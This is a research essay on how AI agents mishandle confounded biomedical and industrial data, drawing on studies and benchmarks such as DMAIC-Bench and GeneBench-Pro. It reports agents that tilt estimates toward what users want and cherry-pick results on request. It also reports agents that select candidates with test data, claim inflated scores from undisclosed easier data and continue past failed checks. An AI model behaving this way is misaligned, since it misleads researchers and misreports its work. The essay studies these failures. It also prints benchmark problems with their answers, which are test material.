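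Changing the statistical test doesn't help either, as Akey's team found with Spielman's data. The correction that Gunsilius and colleagues developed would also leave the artifact in place. It adjusts the p-value to account for the agent's search, but in every subsample of the protein data, most of the patients' readings still come from spring, and the difference in the readings is real.

Agreement among several agents can be misleading for the same reason. They all read the same table, so if it contains the artifact, five competent agents will all report it as a finding. Their agreement is evidence only that the calculation is right. If each agent instead had an independent 5% chance of a false positive on a given protein, all five would be wrong together about three times in ten million.

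The agents may also produce similar ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to interpret findings and propose hypotheses in two natural sciences, and got similar answers. They also argue that adding a critic changes little, because a critic built on the same language model only reorders ideas the model has already produced. That seems too strong for batch effects, since a critic told to find the processing dates could raise a point that no draft contained. Without such instructions, though, a second agent may well accept the same biological explanation as the first.

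### Wishes, scores and stories

Agents don't all choose the same methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent carried out the whole analysis 20 times under each prompt. With the neutral prompt, Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code ran almost three times as many analyses as Codex. Most estimates from both agents were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams' estimates.

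The team then changed the prompt. In one version, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support. In another, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
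| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's support for the hypothesis rose from 10% of runs under the neutral prompt to 90% under the instruction to select, but its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within sampling error. The way it reached a verdict changed more. Under the neutral prompt, ten of its 20 conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Under the instruction to select, only two did. Most of the other runs had never stated a rule or didn't return to it, rather than loosening one.

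The agent was prompted to cherry-pick, so the result is better evidence of obedience than of spontaneous bias. It still shows that correct calculations don't guarantee a correct conclusion. An agent could run a batch check properly, find a problem and still announce a discovery, and a reviewer who reran only the statistics would find no error.

Gentler wording can also affect a model's estimates. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger, with a known average increase of 4.17% by the end. They collected 2,160 responses from 14 models on these data and on a relabeled retail version. The prompts either neutrally asked the model to determine the effect, began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", or asked it to show the opposite. The strongest models tended to give larger estimates when the user wanted an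 increase and estimates closer to zero when the user didn't. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted the most.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more defensible ways to do an analysis and is better at inferring what the user wants. In biomedicine, a user who uploads data from patients and controls usually hopes to find a marker. Allen and Peterson tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, so the pattern may have changed.

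Scores can push an agent toward a result even when no user does. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate machine learning research from the idea to the finished paper. Both generate several candidate projects and use an internal scoring step to decide which to pursue. The researchers took sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst by their results on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and vice versa, and changed nothing else. This should not affect a sound selection step, since the test data are meant for a final check.

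| System and choice | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst candidate | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best candidate | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate | 0% | 49% |

Each figure comes from 200 trials. Both systems were in effect using the test data to choose a candidate, which makes the reported score too optimistic. With confounded biomedical data, they would tend to choose the candidate that best recognized the batch.

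Luo and colleagues found undisclosed changes to the data, but no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering metrics. In one experiment they had corrupted 20 or 30% of the test labels, so no sound method could be expected to score much above 80 or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had sometimes used a subset of the data or made up an easier data set, and the finished paper didn't always mention this.

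A high score can come from hard-coded values too. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude and Codex up to 30 experiments or an hour each to improve a program that processes Quran recitations. All three Codex runs scored better than all three Claude runs. But the Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 six-digit constants each, while the Claude programs contained none, a difference the scores alone would not have shown. The count doesn't separate legitimate constants from memorized answers, and six runs are too few to say much about either agent in general.

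A small demonstration by Kucharski in *The era of the statisticAIn?* shows how readily an agent explains noise. The data described 100 imaginary people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviors, all random. When asked for interesting patterns, Claude Code reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) and suggested that a slight rise among postgraduates might reflect flexible schedules. Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given the number of comparisons. Claude Code counted about 25 tests, multiplied the p-value by 25 to get 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

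A fresh session with the same data produced different findings. Claude Code reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and explained why this would be useful to anyone designing surveys. Multiplying 0.0001 by 25 gives only 0.0025, so the correction that removed the first finding would not have removed this one. Two sessions can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the agent could identify the statistical problem and didn't do so until someone asked.

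These experiments show that agents search, follow scores and respond to what users want. An artifact is likely to get through under those conditions, but none of the experiments included a batch effect. Benchmarks with deliberately flawed data test more directly whether an agent notices an artifact.

### Human analysts made the recorded errors

The strongest reason to doubt the argument is that experienced human researchers made all the major mistakes in the biomedical record. As late as 2010, few microarray studies addressed batch effects at all, so an agent that checked for them half the time would have been a great improvement. City Journal makes a similar point about social science, where mistakes, dubious methods, bias and fraud are common enough that AI could well improve matters, though it would not solve every problem.

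There is some evidence that agents are less biased than people in at least one way. In the immigration study, human teams that favored tougher immigration policy had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. Telling the agents to hold such views didn't shift their average estimates in that direction. The difference between the human teams is small, and an opinion in a prompt isn't the same as one a person has held for years, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents inherit every human weakness.

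So we can't get an error rate for agents from the record. Measuring one would require people and agents to analyze the same confounded data. Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer errors. If agents halve the share of analyses that go wrong but allow ten times as many analyses, the number of false findings rises fivefold. Human errors are also more varied. One laboratory may forget to check the processing dates while another remembers, but if thousands of laboratories use the same agent and it usually skips the check, they will all tend to miss the same problem.

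Agents can also run tedious checks with very little effort. In the immigration study, 90% of Claude Code's plans and 25% of Codex's included repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, but none of the human plans mentioned it. The equivalent in biomedicine is to leave out each batch or hospital in turn. Agents are good at the mechanical side of such work. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues report in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* that Claude Code correctly completed 93.4% of 221 tasks that required reproducing published results from the original data and code.

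Some of the most important checks in biomedical research were also mechanical. Akey's team used the raw files to work out which samples had been processed in the same batch, as did Gilad and Mizrahi-Man. An agent with access to such files could do the same in minutes for every data set in an archive.

More checks don't always improve judgment. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognized this every time. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. Someone who wants an independent check should therefore withhold the published answer, although an agent might still recall it from training. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises the problem of what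 to conclude when an analysis that is easy to run returns dozens of answers. If an effect vanishes after adjustment for batch, somebody has to decide whether the adjustment removed an artifact or a real difference.

The last reply is that agents leave a full record. An agent's code and logs can show all the failed models, which a human analyst may forget. Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps by having a language model audit projects, half of which contained a known flaw. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

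That is a real gain, but the auditor still missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. The auditor was a small 2025 model, and current ones would probably do better, but some problems are harder to find in logs than others. An auditor can see directly that an agent tried 40 pipelines and reported one, but to detect a confounded contrast it has to notice that something is missing, for example that no line of code reads the processing date.

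### Where the comparison with image classifiers fails

Studies of X-ray and pathology models offer the clearest evidence that software can learn to identify the hospital instead of the disease. Their findings apply directly to any classifier an agent trains, which has the same weakness, but much less closely to the agent itself.

An image classifier has only images and labels, so it can't find out that two hospitals used different scanners, or that this matters. An agent can read column names, look up how the laboratory processed the samples, ask the user for the dates and decline to draw a conclusion. The language model behind it has also learned from text about batch effects. Bisht and colleagues object that published text leaves out much of what laboratory workers know about artifacts, such as which measurements look suspiciously clean. The objection is fair for the peculiarities of one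 laboratory, but much less so for batch effects in general, which have a large literature.

In other respects an agent is harder to deal with than a trained classifier. A classifier responds to the same X-ray the same way every time, which makes experiments like DeGrave's marker swap possible, but an agent may check for batches in one session and not in another. An agent also chooses which results the reader will see and explains why they make sense, whereas a classifier outputs only a score.

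An agent is again more like a classifier when it works in a scoring loop. ERA, for instance, repeatedly rewrites high-scoring programs, which is similar to how training lowers a classifier's error. If recognizing the batch improves the score, the agent has to accept a worse score to act on what it has learned about batch effects.

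## What AI agents did when given flawed or confounded data

An agent that reports an artifact as a discovery may have missed the fault in the data, or found it and continued anyway. The difference matters because extra checks help only if the agent acts on the results. Benchmarks published in 2026 contain evidence of both failures.

DMAIC-Bench (Peng et al., October 2026) tests this most directly. It mostly concerns factories, and its name comes from a common method for improving industrial quality, whose five phases are Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control. The method suits this question because it has explicit rules about which checks an analysis depends on.

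### The same task with a passed or failed check

An engineer needs a reliable gauge to judge whether parts meet their specification. Under the standard Peng and colleagues applied, a gauge fails if it contributes more than 30% of the variation in the measurements or can't distinguish at least five categories of part. The process also has to be stable before the engineer calculates a capability index, which measures how comfortably the output stays within the specification limits. If either check fails, the index can be calculated correctly and still mean nothing. Similarly, a comparison of patients with controls depends on a check for batch confounding.

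The benchmark's 97 tasks are versions of 15 cases with different simulated data. At 40 points in the workflows, a check passes in some versions and fails in others. If the check passes, the agent should take the planned next step (a "go" decision). If it fails, the agent should stop or switch to another analysis (a "no-go" decision). An agent therefore can't get every decision right by always continuing or always stopping.

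Agents requested the data one set at a time, ran their own code, and produced a log of their analyses and a report for the plant's quality manager. The instructions said that the agents' choice of approach would count toward the score, but did not name the checks that mattered or mention that stopping early could count as completing the task.

In September 2026, Peng and colleagues ran 13 models:

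- OpenAI: GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1
- DeepSeek: DeepSeek-v4-pro and DeepSeek-v4-flash
- Zhipu: GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash
- Alibaba: Qwen3.8-max and Qwen3.8-flash
- Moonshot: Kimi-k3

On average, the agents were right in 92% of go decisions (95% CI 86 to 97%) and 19% of no-go decisions (95% CI 8 to 30%). Across models, accuracy on no-go decisions ranged from 10% for Qwen3.8-flash to 25% for GPT-5.6-luna.

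In one case, inspectors on an electronics assembly line accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the line has to keep its reject rate at or below 2%. The team has compared the inspectors' calls with an answer key, rewritten the criteria after a poor result, and repeated the comparison. The team measures agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one version, the lowest kappa in the second comparison is 0.94, and the agent should go on to analyze the production records. In another, it is 0.55, which fails the check, and the agent should stop because unreliable inspections can't give a reliable reject rate.

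All 13 agents calculated the 0.55 correctly and then analyzed the production records anyway. Each ran between 3 and 32 analyses beyond the three the task required. GPT-6-astra's report stated that the new criteria had not produced a reliable measurement system. It then gave a reject rate of 1.25% and a capability index of 2.24, with a note that this was not a certification.

### How often agents had the right diagnosis

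The 13 agents faced 676 no-go decisions in total and got 548 of them wrong. Peng and colleagues sorted these errors by what the agent had reported about the failed check:

| What the agent reported | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct value | 201 | 37% |
| A wrong value | 111 | 20% |
| A value that would have justified continuing | 101 | 18% |
| Nothing, because it had not run the check | 82 | 15% |
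| No value, although it had run the check | 51 | 9% |
| A value that could not be verified | 2 | under 1% |

In 201 cases, the agent had the correct value and continued regardless. In at least 183, a third of the total, it missed the problem because it never ran the check or got a result that looked like a pass. The other 164 are harder to classify because the agent's value was wrong but may still have failed the check.

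When an agent reported the correct value, it chose the right route in only 71 of 272 decisions (26%). In the remaining no-go decisions, agents chose the right route 14% of the time. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much a correct diagnosis helps, but a correct diagnosis clearly wasn't enough to ensure the right choice.

In 174 of the 201 errors, the log lists the failed check before the analysis it should have prevented. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the agent carried on despite the result. The agent writes the log itself, and a single script can run both the check and the analysis, so the agent may not have looked at the check's result before running the analysis.

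In 18 tasks, the process was unstable, so the agent should have switched to a different analysis. The 13 agents attempted each of these tasks once, for 234 attempts, and followed the correct route in six. In 216, they calculated the capability index anyway. Repeating the tasks didn't solve the problem. When Peng and colleagues ran every task three times, 11 of the 13 models got none of the 18 tasks right on all three attempts.

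Peng and colleagues call this tendency to keep running analyses "action bias" but do not claim to know its cause. Agents may be trying to be thorough. They ran between 92 and 100% of the required analyses, but for most models at least a third of what they ran was unnecessary. The instructions also listed 50 statistical methods, which may have encouraged them to try more. At two points where a successful test meant that the agent should move on, agents often went back and ran analyses that the result had made unnecessary. This fits a habit of doing everything available better than a preference for going forward.

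### What the reports concluded

The scoring so far counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the report warns the reader not to rely on it. A human analyst might calculate such a number out of curiosity and leave it out of the conclusion. Peng and colleagues therefore asked experts certified in the method to review 60 decisions from 11 of the agents, without knowing how the automatic scorer had rated them. The review excluded the two Qwen models, which had not finished in time.

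The sample included 40 no-go decisions, and the agent had taken the wrong route in 32. In 17 of those, the agent's report stated a conclusion that the failed check ruled out or recommended an action based on it. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to represent all of the 11 agents' no-go decisions, Peng and colleagues estimate that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports in 47% of them, with an interval from 31 to 61%.

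| Standard applied to the reviewed decisions | Go decisions correct | No-go decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden calculation | 90% | 17% |
| Experts' judgment of the report | 75% | 50% |

By the experts' standard, the gap between go and no-go decisions shrinks from 73 percentage points to 25, partly because 30% of reports on the go side claimed more than the evidence supported. The 47% is the better guide to how often an agent would mislead a careful reader. The stricter figure still matters when nobody reads the report carefully. If an agent finds complete confounding but still lists 300 genes and labels the list "descriptive", a person may take the warning seriously, but a program that takes the list as input will probably use the genes anyway.

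No human solved the tasks, so these results can't show that agents are worse than people. Practitioners don't follow the rules consistently either. Peng and colleagues' private collection of reports from 155 industrial projects contained 63 gauge studies, and only 16 of those studies applied the rule about five distinct categories.

### Permission to stop

An agent may continue after a failed check because it assumes that an unfinished project will count as a failure. To test this, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions telling agents that stopping at a failed check was a complete answer, that continuing past one would earn nothing, and that a short report would not lose credit. The table gives the results for six of the models. The go figures are lower than the 92% above because they cover all 248 go decisions in the benchmark, including those with no matching no-go version.

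| Model | No-go correct, before → after | Go correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 21% → 42% | 79% → 77% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21% → 38% | 81% → 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% → 25% | 78% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

Permission made a large difference to GPT-6-astra, but the other 12 models stayed below 50% on no-go decisions, so a bias toward finishing explains only part of the problem. In the circuit board task with the failed check, GPT-6-astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped at the right point once they had permission. Claude Opus 5 reduced its extra work to one test, and most of the others continued much as before.

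GPT-6-astra's improvement had a cost, because it also became less likely to continue when it should have. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often checks fail. If q is the share of no-go decisions, permission reduces the total number of errors when

0.56q > 0.15(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 21%. In the benchmark, 52 of the 300 decisions were no-go decisions, or 17%, so GPT-6-astra made slightly more errors overall with permission than without it. But the formula gives both kinds of error the same weight. A false biomarker that leads to a clinical trial would usually cost much more than an analysis that stops needlessly and waits for a person to restart it. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 27 points on no-go decisions and lost nothing on go decisions, so the cost isn't inevitable.

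Peng and colleagues preregistered a follow-up experiment comparing several instructions. They chose the models that had gained most and least from permission, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek-v4-pro, and ran 32 paired tasks three times under each of five conditions, for a total of 960 runs.

| Instruction | GPT-6-astra, no-go / go | DeepSeek-v4-pro, no-go / go |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% / 81% | 19% / 78% |
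| Permission to stop | 70% / 70% | 19% / 79% |
| Permission, reworded | 70% / 73% | 28% / 82% |
| Rule against continuing | 33% / 40% | 44% / 77% |
| Rule plus automatic reminders | 47% / 50% | 49% / 81% |

The rule prohibited agents from running an analysis whose precondition had failed, and it listed the main preconditions. It helped DeepSeek-v4-pro without clear harm. For GPT-6-astra, it halved accuracy on go decisions, and the gain on no-go decisions was small enough to be due to chance. An instruction that helps one model can harm another. A test with only no-go decisions would not have shown this harm.

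The reminders help distinguish missing a problem from ignoring it. In this condition, the agent could enter each value into a program that reported whether the precondition held. DeepSeek-v4-pro used the program in all 96 of its runs, and in 67 of them the program reported that a precondition did not hold. The agent's accuracy on no-go decisions was still only 49%, and the improvement over the rule alone was within the range of chance.

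### Sixteen tasks in genomics

Peng and colleagues also built 16 tasks on genomic data, which are much closer to the problems in the biomedical record. In some, the agent had to check RNA sequencing data for batch confounding before comparing gene activity between groups. The others were genetic association studies, in which the agent had to check for population structure, a form of confounding by ancestry. If patients and controls differ in ancestry, any variant that is more common in one ancestral group can appear to be linked to the disease.

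Only the three OpenAI models took these tasks. The main version of the instructions gave the thresholds for each check and the consequence of failing it. Over three attempts, two of the models got 22 and 23 of 24 no-go decisions right, and GPT-5.6-luna got 17. In nine of the ten errors, the agent correctly calculated a result that should have stopped it but did not stop.

In another version, Peng and colleagues kept the thresholds but left out the consequences of failing a check. The table combines the first attempts of all three models.

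| No-go decisions | Thresholds and consequences | Thresholds only |
|---|---|---|
| RNA sequencing | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Genetic association, all checks | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Genetic association, population structure only | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The most encouraging result in the benchmark was for RNA sequencing, where agents given a stated threshold acted correctly every time, even without an explanation of what a failed check meant. For population structure, all six decisions were wrong once that explanation was removed. The models may have learned from the large literature on batch effects that a confounded comparison of gene activity can't be interpreted, but they may have assumed that a routine adjustment would be enough for population structure. The results don't test either possibility.

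These samples are small. Even if the 12 decisions were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and six failures out of six would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 46%. Decisions by related models on similar tasks aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Under the standard factory instructions, the same three models got between 21 and 25% of no-go decisions right, compared with 71 to 96% in genomics. This difference does not show that agents are better at genomics than at factory work, because the genomics instructions included thresholds and consequences that the factory instructions left out. The tasks also differed in where the checks fell and in which data the agents could obtain before passing them. Clearer instructions probably explain some of the difference but may not explain all of it, since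 the explicit rule in the follow-up experiment raised GPT-6-astra only to 33% on the factory tasks. Separating these influences would require running both kinds of task with equally detailed instructions.

### GeneBench-Pro

In DMAIC-Bench, an agent chooses between a few possible next steps. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a benchmark that OpenAI released in June 2026, is less structured. In each of its 129 problems, the agent gets a short question and several files of realistic, messy data from genetics or a related field. The agent has to find the faults in the data, choose a method and return an answer, usually one or more numbers.

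The data are simulated, so the correct answer is known. A typical problem has six points where a plausible wrong choice would change the answer, and the agent passes only if every part of its final answer is right.

| Model | Pass rate, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% |
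| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% |

These scores are lower than the agents' skill at individual steps would suggest. If passing a problem required six independent choices and an agent made each one correctly 82% of the time, it would pass about 30% of problems (0.82⁶). The actual choices aren't independent, and some problems are much harder than others. With up to ten attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 46% of the problems and solved another 30% at least half the time.

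The models tested predate GPT-6-astra, and scores were rising quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) predicted that models might solve nearly all the problems by the end of the year. The table is therefore more useful as evidence of the kinds of failure than as a measure of current ability.

A pass rate can't show whether an agent missed a fault or ignored it, so Li and Ho read some of the agents' explanations of their work. In many failures, the agent had found the relevant clue but treated it as a minor data-cleaning task, when the clue should have changed the rest of the analysis. Li and Ho call this the "notice-act gap".

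In one example, a laboratory measured a protein through six of its fragments, called peptides, and ran a reference sample on every plate. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both discarded four damaged reference readings and used the rest to correct for differences between plates. But two of the six peptides responded to a genetic variant differently from the others, which suggested that the variant was interfering with the measurement of those two. GPT-5.5 averaged all six anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the responses, dropped the two inconsistent peptides and averaged the other four.

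Both models correctly handled the plate effect, which had a standard remedy. GPT-5.5 failed at the next step, where it had to question whether all the corrected numbers measured the same thing. Li and Ho selected such examples by hand, so the examples can't establish how common this failure is compared with missing a fault.

OpenAI reported that Lex Flagel of the company Gencove, one of the experts who reviewed the problems, thought most agents failed because of discrepancies in the data and "aren't cautious enough about data issues". Another reviewer, Cyrillus Tan of the New York Genome Center, warned that the wording of a task can greatly affect which analyses seem permissible. The DMAIC-Bench experiments with different instructions support that warning.

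### A batch effect in a gene-mapping problem

OpenAI has made ten of the problems public. One is described in its *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) on mapping a gene in a population with eight founders. The agent gets data from 120 inbred lines of an unnamed organism. Each line's chromosomes are a patchwork of segments from the founders, F1 to F8. The agent has to find a gene on chromosome 1 that affects a measured trait, then report its position in centimorgans (cM), a unit of genetic distance, and which founder supplied the version that raises the trait.

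The analysis has four main steps:

1. Put the 220 genetic markers in order, because the file lists them out of sequence.
2. Work out which founder each segment came from. A marker has only two possible values, 0 and 1, so several founders share each value. The neighboring markers narrow down the choice, and a standard statistical model turns them into a probability for each founder.
3. Repair two markers whose 0s and 1s are reversed. They disagree with their neighbors in 43% and 41% of cases, compared with less than 5% for any other marker.
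4. Test each position on chromosome 1 for a link between founder and trait, with batch included in the regression.

Being in one of the two batches, the high batch, raises the trait by 3 units, while the F5 version of the gene raises it by about 2. The simulation put lines with a segment from F1, F2, F3 or F4 near 20 cM in the high batch and the rest in the other. Ancestry near 20 cM therefore predicts the trait even though no gene there affects it.

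OpenAI calculated what an agent would report if it skipped one of the steps:

| Analysis | Position | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 48.64 cM | F5 |
| Batch left out | 18.40 cM | F2 |
| Reversed markers left unrepaired | 43.31 cM | F4 |
| Founders not inferred | 42.05 cM | F1 |

The position must be within 3 cM of the correct one to pass, so all three shortcuts fail. Leaving out batch gives the most misleading result, because the peak at 18.40 cM looks like an ordinary genetic finding even though it points to the wrong part of the chromosome and the wrong founder.

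An agent that averaged the trait within each batch would get 1.9 and 4.2. It could then check whether batch was related to ancestry. Near 20 cM, the average probability that a segment came from one of the first four founders is 7% in one batch and 97% in the other. An agent could still fail by mentioning this in a note on data quality but leaving batch out of the final regression.

The official answer, a position near 49 cM, is incomplete. Ancestry near 20 cM and batch are completely confounded in the simulation, so the data can't rule out a second gene there that separates the same two groups of founders. The agent's estimate of ancestry is slightly imperfect, so its correlation with batch is 0.95 rather than 1. By the earlier formula, adjusting for batch multiplies the variance of an estimated effect near 20 cM by 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10. The 120 lines then carry about as much information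 about that effect as 12 lines in a balanced study. In a real laboratory, a careful report would give the position near 49 cM and add that the region around 20 cM remains unresolved, though the benchmark gives no credit for that addition.

### Plate effects and a decision about a drug target

Another public problem is about choosing drug targets. OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) on an RNA called LINC473 starts with a laboratory that has slowed the growth of cells by switching off a stretch of DNA. The stretch produces LINC473, but switching it off also silences a neighboring gene, KIN1. Either could explain the slower growth. (Both names are invented.)

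In a follow-up experiment, the laboratory attacks the RNA directly with an enzyme and 20 guides, short sequences that direct the enzyme to different parts of the RNA. It divides the guides among three plates, each of which lowers the growth readings by a different amount. The guides that best target the main form of the RNA are on the plate with the largest shift, so treatment and plate are confounded. But the laboratory also remeasures 18 guides from the first experiment, six on each plate, as reference samples for estimating each plate's shift.

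| Plate correction | Estimated effect of removing the RNA |
|---|---|
| None | −0.181 |
| The same shift for all three plates | −0.119 |
| A separate shift for each plate | −0.048 |

The effect is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no change in growth. Without correction, it appears almost four times too large. Shifting every plate's values by the same amount removes only about half of the error, because it ignores the differences between plates.

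The agent also has to decide whether LINC473 should go forward as a drug target. LINC473 qualifies only if the RNA's own effect is −0.08 or stronger and the effect of KIN1 is weaker than −0.25. An agent that ignored the plates would wrongly find that LINC473 met the first condition. But if it handled the rest of the analysis correctly, it would estimate the effect of KIN1 at −0.638 and still correctly reject LINC473. This agent would fail GeneBench-Pro, which also grades the two estimates, but it would get full marks on a benchmark that graded only the decision.

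### Missing batch labels and unanswerable questions

In both public problems, the files identify the batch or plate, so the agent has to use this information but doesn't have to discover that it exists. Published tables often omit it, as in the mouse ENCODE case. An agent that reliably adjusts for a column named "batch" might never look for batch information when that column is missing. The perfect RNA sequencing result in DMAIC-Bench is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a missing column, because the instructions had already set a threshold for the check.

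GeneBench-Pro also leaves out questions that the data can't answer. Its designers required every problem to have one answer that the files support. This makes grading fair, but it excludes problems where the effect the agent has to estimate is completely confounded, so an agent can't pass by replying that the effect isn't estimable. According to Peng and colleagues, two benchmarks of statistical reasoning, StatQA and P-Bench, have a similar limitation. They ask for one analysis at a time, supply the data at the start and contain no task in which the right action is to stop or change course.

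The prompts also call for unusual care. The public GeneBench-Pro problems include an instruction not to take shortcuts and a warning that the quality of the agent's reasoning will affect its grade. A researcher who uploads a table and asks for interesting patterns gives no such warning.

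## Testing on held-out sites

A test can expose a site effect that an agent hasn't noticed. If a model has learned to recognize hospitals, its performance should fall at a hospital whose data wasn't used to build it. The usual way of testing a model doesn't provide this check.

Analysts typically set aside a random sample of about a fifth of the patients for testing, so the training and test data include the same hospitals with the same disease rates. In the earlier example of two hospitals where 40% and 5% of the patients were ill, a model that recognizes only the hospital would still have an AUC of about 0.75 in such a test, and a larger test set would only make that estimate more precise. At a third hospital, the model's AUC would be about 0.5.

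### Leaving out one site at a time

A held-out site is a hospital, laboratory or batch whose data the analyst keeps out of model building and uses only for testing. When a study has several sites, each can take a turn:

1. Set aside all the data from one site.
2. Using only the other sites, carry out every step that learns from data. This includes filling in missing values, normalization, batch correction, feature selection, training and the choice of a cutoff.
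3. Freeze the result, apply it to the site that was set aside, and calculate the AUC among that site's patients only.
4. Put the data back, set aside the next site and start again from nothing.
5. Report the result for every site as well as the average.

An agent can easily let data from the held-out hospital leak into training. If it picks the 50 genes that best separate patients from controls in the whole data set before rotating through the hospitals as test sites, the held-out hospital's data has already influenced which genes were chosen. Batch-correcting all the hospitals together leaks information in a similar way. Tuning settings such as the number of genes requires a second rotation inside the first. With six hospitals, one is the test site while each of the other five is used in turn as the tuning site. If a classifier is built on a foundation model, a hospital isn't fully held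 out if the foundation model was trained on its slides.

In the third step, pooling the predictions from several hospitals before calculating the AUC would bring back the pairs of patients from different hospitals that inflated the pooled AUC in the pneumonia study.

The same procedure works for batches, plates and donors. If 12 donors each supply 1,000 cells, a random split puts cells from every donor in both the training and test data, and a model can score well by recognizing the donors. Leaving out one donor at a time treats the study as having 12 independent units rather than 12,000.

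*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten benchmarks whose test data differ from their training data, includes one with held-out batches. A laboratory had run the same cell experiment 51 times, and a model had to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in an image had received. After training on 33 of the runs, the model identified the correct treatment for 35.9% of new images from the same wells and 29.9% of images from 14 other runs. Both figures are far above chance, so most of what the model had learned carried over to new batches.

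### Tumor slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas, the source of the disputed data on bacteria in tumors, also contains more than 20,000 digital slides. Researchers have used them to train models that predict mutations, survival and other features from a tumor's appearance, often without testing the models on any other collection. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of this performance depended on the same hospitals appearing in both the training and test data. They studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer.

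The data met both conditions for a shortcut. The hospitals' patients differed, for example in cancer stage for all six cancer types, and a network could easily recognize the hospital from a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical information, such as age and stage, averaged 0.623, so the slides revealed much more about the hospital than the mix of patients did. After color normalization, the average AUC for recognizing the hospital from a slide was still above 0.85 for every cancer.

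Neural networks can tell slides apart by very small differences in color. In a simulation with slides from one hospital, Howard and colleagues raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 slides by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still at least 0.934 after normalization.

The main experiment divided the patients into thirds, trained a model on two of them and tested it on the other, in rotation. In the standard version, patients from the same hospital could be in any third. In the other version, which Howard and colleagues call preserved-site cross-validation, each hospital's patients all went into the same third. Some of the largest changes were:

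| Feature predicted from the slide | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung, squamous cell | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| No progression within three years | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |

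When the training and test data came from different hospitals, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across 58 features. Standard testing had suggested that 56 of these features were predictable. The AUC fell for 51 of the 56, and 20 were no longer detectable. With the best color normalization, 17.5% became undetectable instead of 35.7%.

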